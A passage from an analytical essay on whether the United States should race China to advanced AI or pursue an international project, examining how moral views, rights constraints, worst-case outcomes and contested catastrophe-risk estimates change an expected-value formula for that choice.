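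Aarne and Petrie face the same problem when they ask whether an agreement on AI chips would hold. They score mutual cooperation at 1 and winning at 1.5. A state that wanted as much territory and as many resources as possible might score winning at 2 to 10, while one content with what it has might score it near 1. With winning at 1.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state would break the agreement only if it had more than a 74% chance of winning. With winning at 2, the threshold falls to 56%. They also admit that it is unrealistic to score defeat as low as catastrophe, since a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Scoring defeat higher would make breaking the agreement more tempting.

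### Whose future counts

Moral views affect the answer mostly through the values in the formula. Counting trillions of future people makes permanent losses, such as extinction and lock-in, far more important than temporary ones, such as a war from which people recover or a delay of a few decades. But it does not in itself favour racing or ceding. If every future without catastrophe contains a thousand times as many people, all the scores rise a thousandfold and the ranking stays the same.

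Delay matters much more to someone who counts only people alive today. The 2024 analysis assumed that the international project would take about 20 years longer than a race. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so about 1.2 billion would die during the delay. If advanced AI could have prevented a quarter of those deaths, the delay would lead to 300 million avoidable deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction from 15% to 2% would save an expected 1.1 billion or so of the 8.2 billion people now alive, so the project would still be better than a race. But if AI could have prevented all of the deaths during the delay, slightly more people would die because of the delay than the lower extinction risk would save. For someone who gives equal weight to people born over the next million years, a 20-year delay would hardly matter.

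The same choice affects *d*, the share of value lost in a war. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would wipe out about 60% of the present population. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future might put the loss much lower if the survivors rebuilt a good society, or close to 100% if the war led to permanent tyranny.

People who take a long view can also disagree about *V_C*, even if they agree completely about life in China today. The utilitarians who expect more moral progress in a free society might give a Chinese-led future a tenth of the value of the best future, while someone who shares Peter McCluskey's doubts might score Chinese-led and American-led futures nearly the same.

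### Rights and the worst outcomes

Under the formula, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. People who treat rights as constraints reject this. On their view, a government may not expose billions of foreigners to a serious risk of death without their consent, even if the expected benefits are greater. Many of them would therefore forbid racing in the case shown in the last row of the sensitivity table, where it has the higher expected value but adds about 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

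An advocate of racing can answer that people who would live under a permanent dictatorship have rights too. Opponents can reply that the United States would itself create the danger by racing, while by ceding it would only fail to prevent what China did. Many people think this distinction matters, but it matters less if the United States could easily have prevented the harm. A ban on imposing any risk would be impossible to follow, since ordinary industry and air travel put strangers at risk. A workable constraint therefore has to limit how much risk is acceptable, and choosing that limit again requires numbers.

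Other people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. If extinction is the worst, they should choose the option with the lowest *r*. But some futures could be worse than extinction, for example if a ruler used AI to torture people indefinitely. The 2024 analysis allowed for this by letting values fall below 0. Its ranges imply about a 5% chance that a Chinese-led future after a race would be worse than extinction, and less than one chance in 10,000 for an American-led one. Overall, the chance of a future worse than extinction was about 2% for racing and about 2.5% for ceding.

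In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, Romeo describes what China might do with a decisive strategic advantage, and considers the story's ending roughly the most likely. Romeo thinks a much worse ending would probably require leaders who valued suffering for its own sake, and doesn't find that very likely. A colleague agreed that the ending was plausible but was still quite worried about much worse ones.

The formula needs the average outcome, which can be far below the most likely one. Suppose ceding usually leads to a future worth 0.85 but has a 5% chance of leading to one worth −5. The average is 0.95 × 0.85 − 0.05 × 5, or about 0.56. If only Chinese-led futures had this risk, racing would look much better. If American-led futures had it too, racing would be worth about 0.50 and ceding 0.47, a gap about as small as in the original analysis. The worst outcomes are therefore a reason to race only if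 they are more likely under China than under the United States, or if racing makes them less likely in some other way.

### Objections to putting numbers on the choice

Some readers of the 2024 analysis dismissed its numbers as false precision. One argued that with so many arbitrary inputs, ranking the possible futures from best to worst would have been just as useful. But a ranking is not enough to choose between risky options. Most people in the debate prefer an American-led future to a Chinese-led one, and either to extinction, yet they disagree about racing because they disagree about how large the differences are and how likely each outcome is.

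A probability estimate can also be ambiguous. *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower* attaches a figure of 70% to the claim that the United States is much more likely than China to build transformative AI first. A commenter pointed out that this was unclear. The figure could be the chance that the United States comes first, or the author's confidence that the United States is the clear favourite. The two readings would give different values of *p* in the formula.

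Published estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Aarne and Petrie cite, the median AI researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues use 15% for a winner that races, and Gan's main scenario starts from 75%. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they vary enough that people can find a respectable source for whatever conclusion they want. Around the time of the 2024 analysis, another writer built a similar model in which racing was harmful, and needed implausible inputs to make it look beneficial. The two analyses differed mainly on whether a Chinese project without a race would be safer than an American project in a race.

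Rendall and colleagues argue against racing without estimating its expected value. They think the effects of AGI and superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict, because nobody knows how the technology will develop or how societies will respond, and each affects the other. For instance, faster growth might ease conflicts over scarce resources, and AI might help monitor arms agreements. A formula with one number for the risk of war leaves out most of these interactions.

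But a government that refuses to estimate the odds still has to choose. If officials favour racing while accepting that it has an even chance of success and would cut the chance of avoiding disaster by a fifth, they must think a Chinese-led future would be at least a third worse than an American-led one. The only exception is if they reject expected value. They may have good reasons for their view, which others can then ask them to explain.
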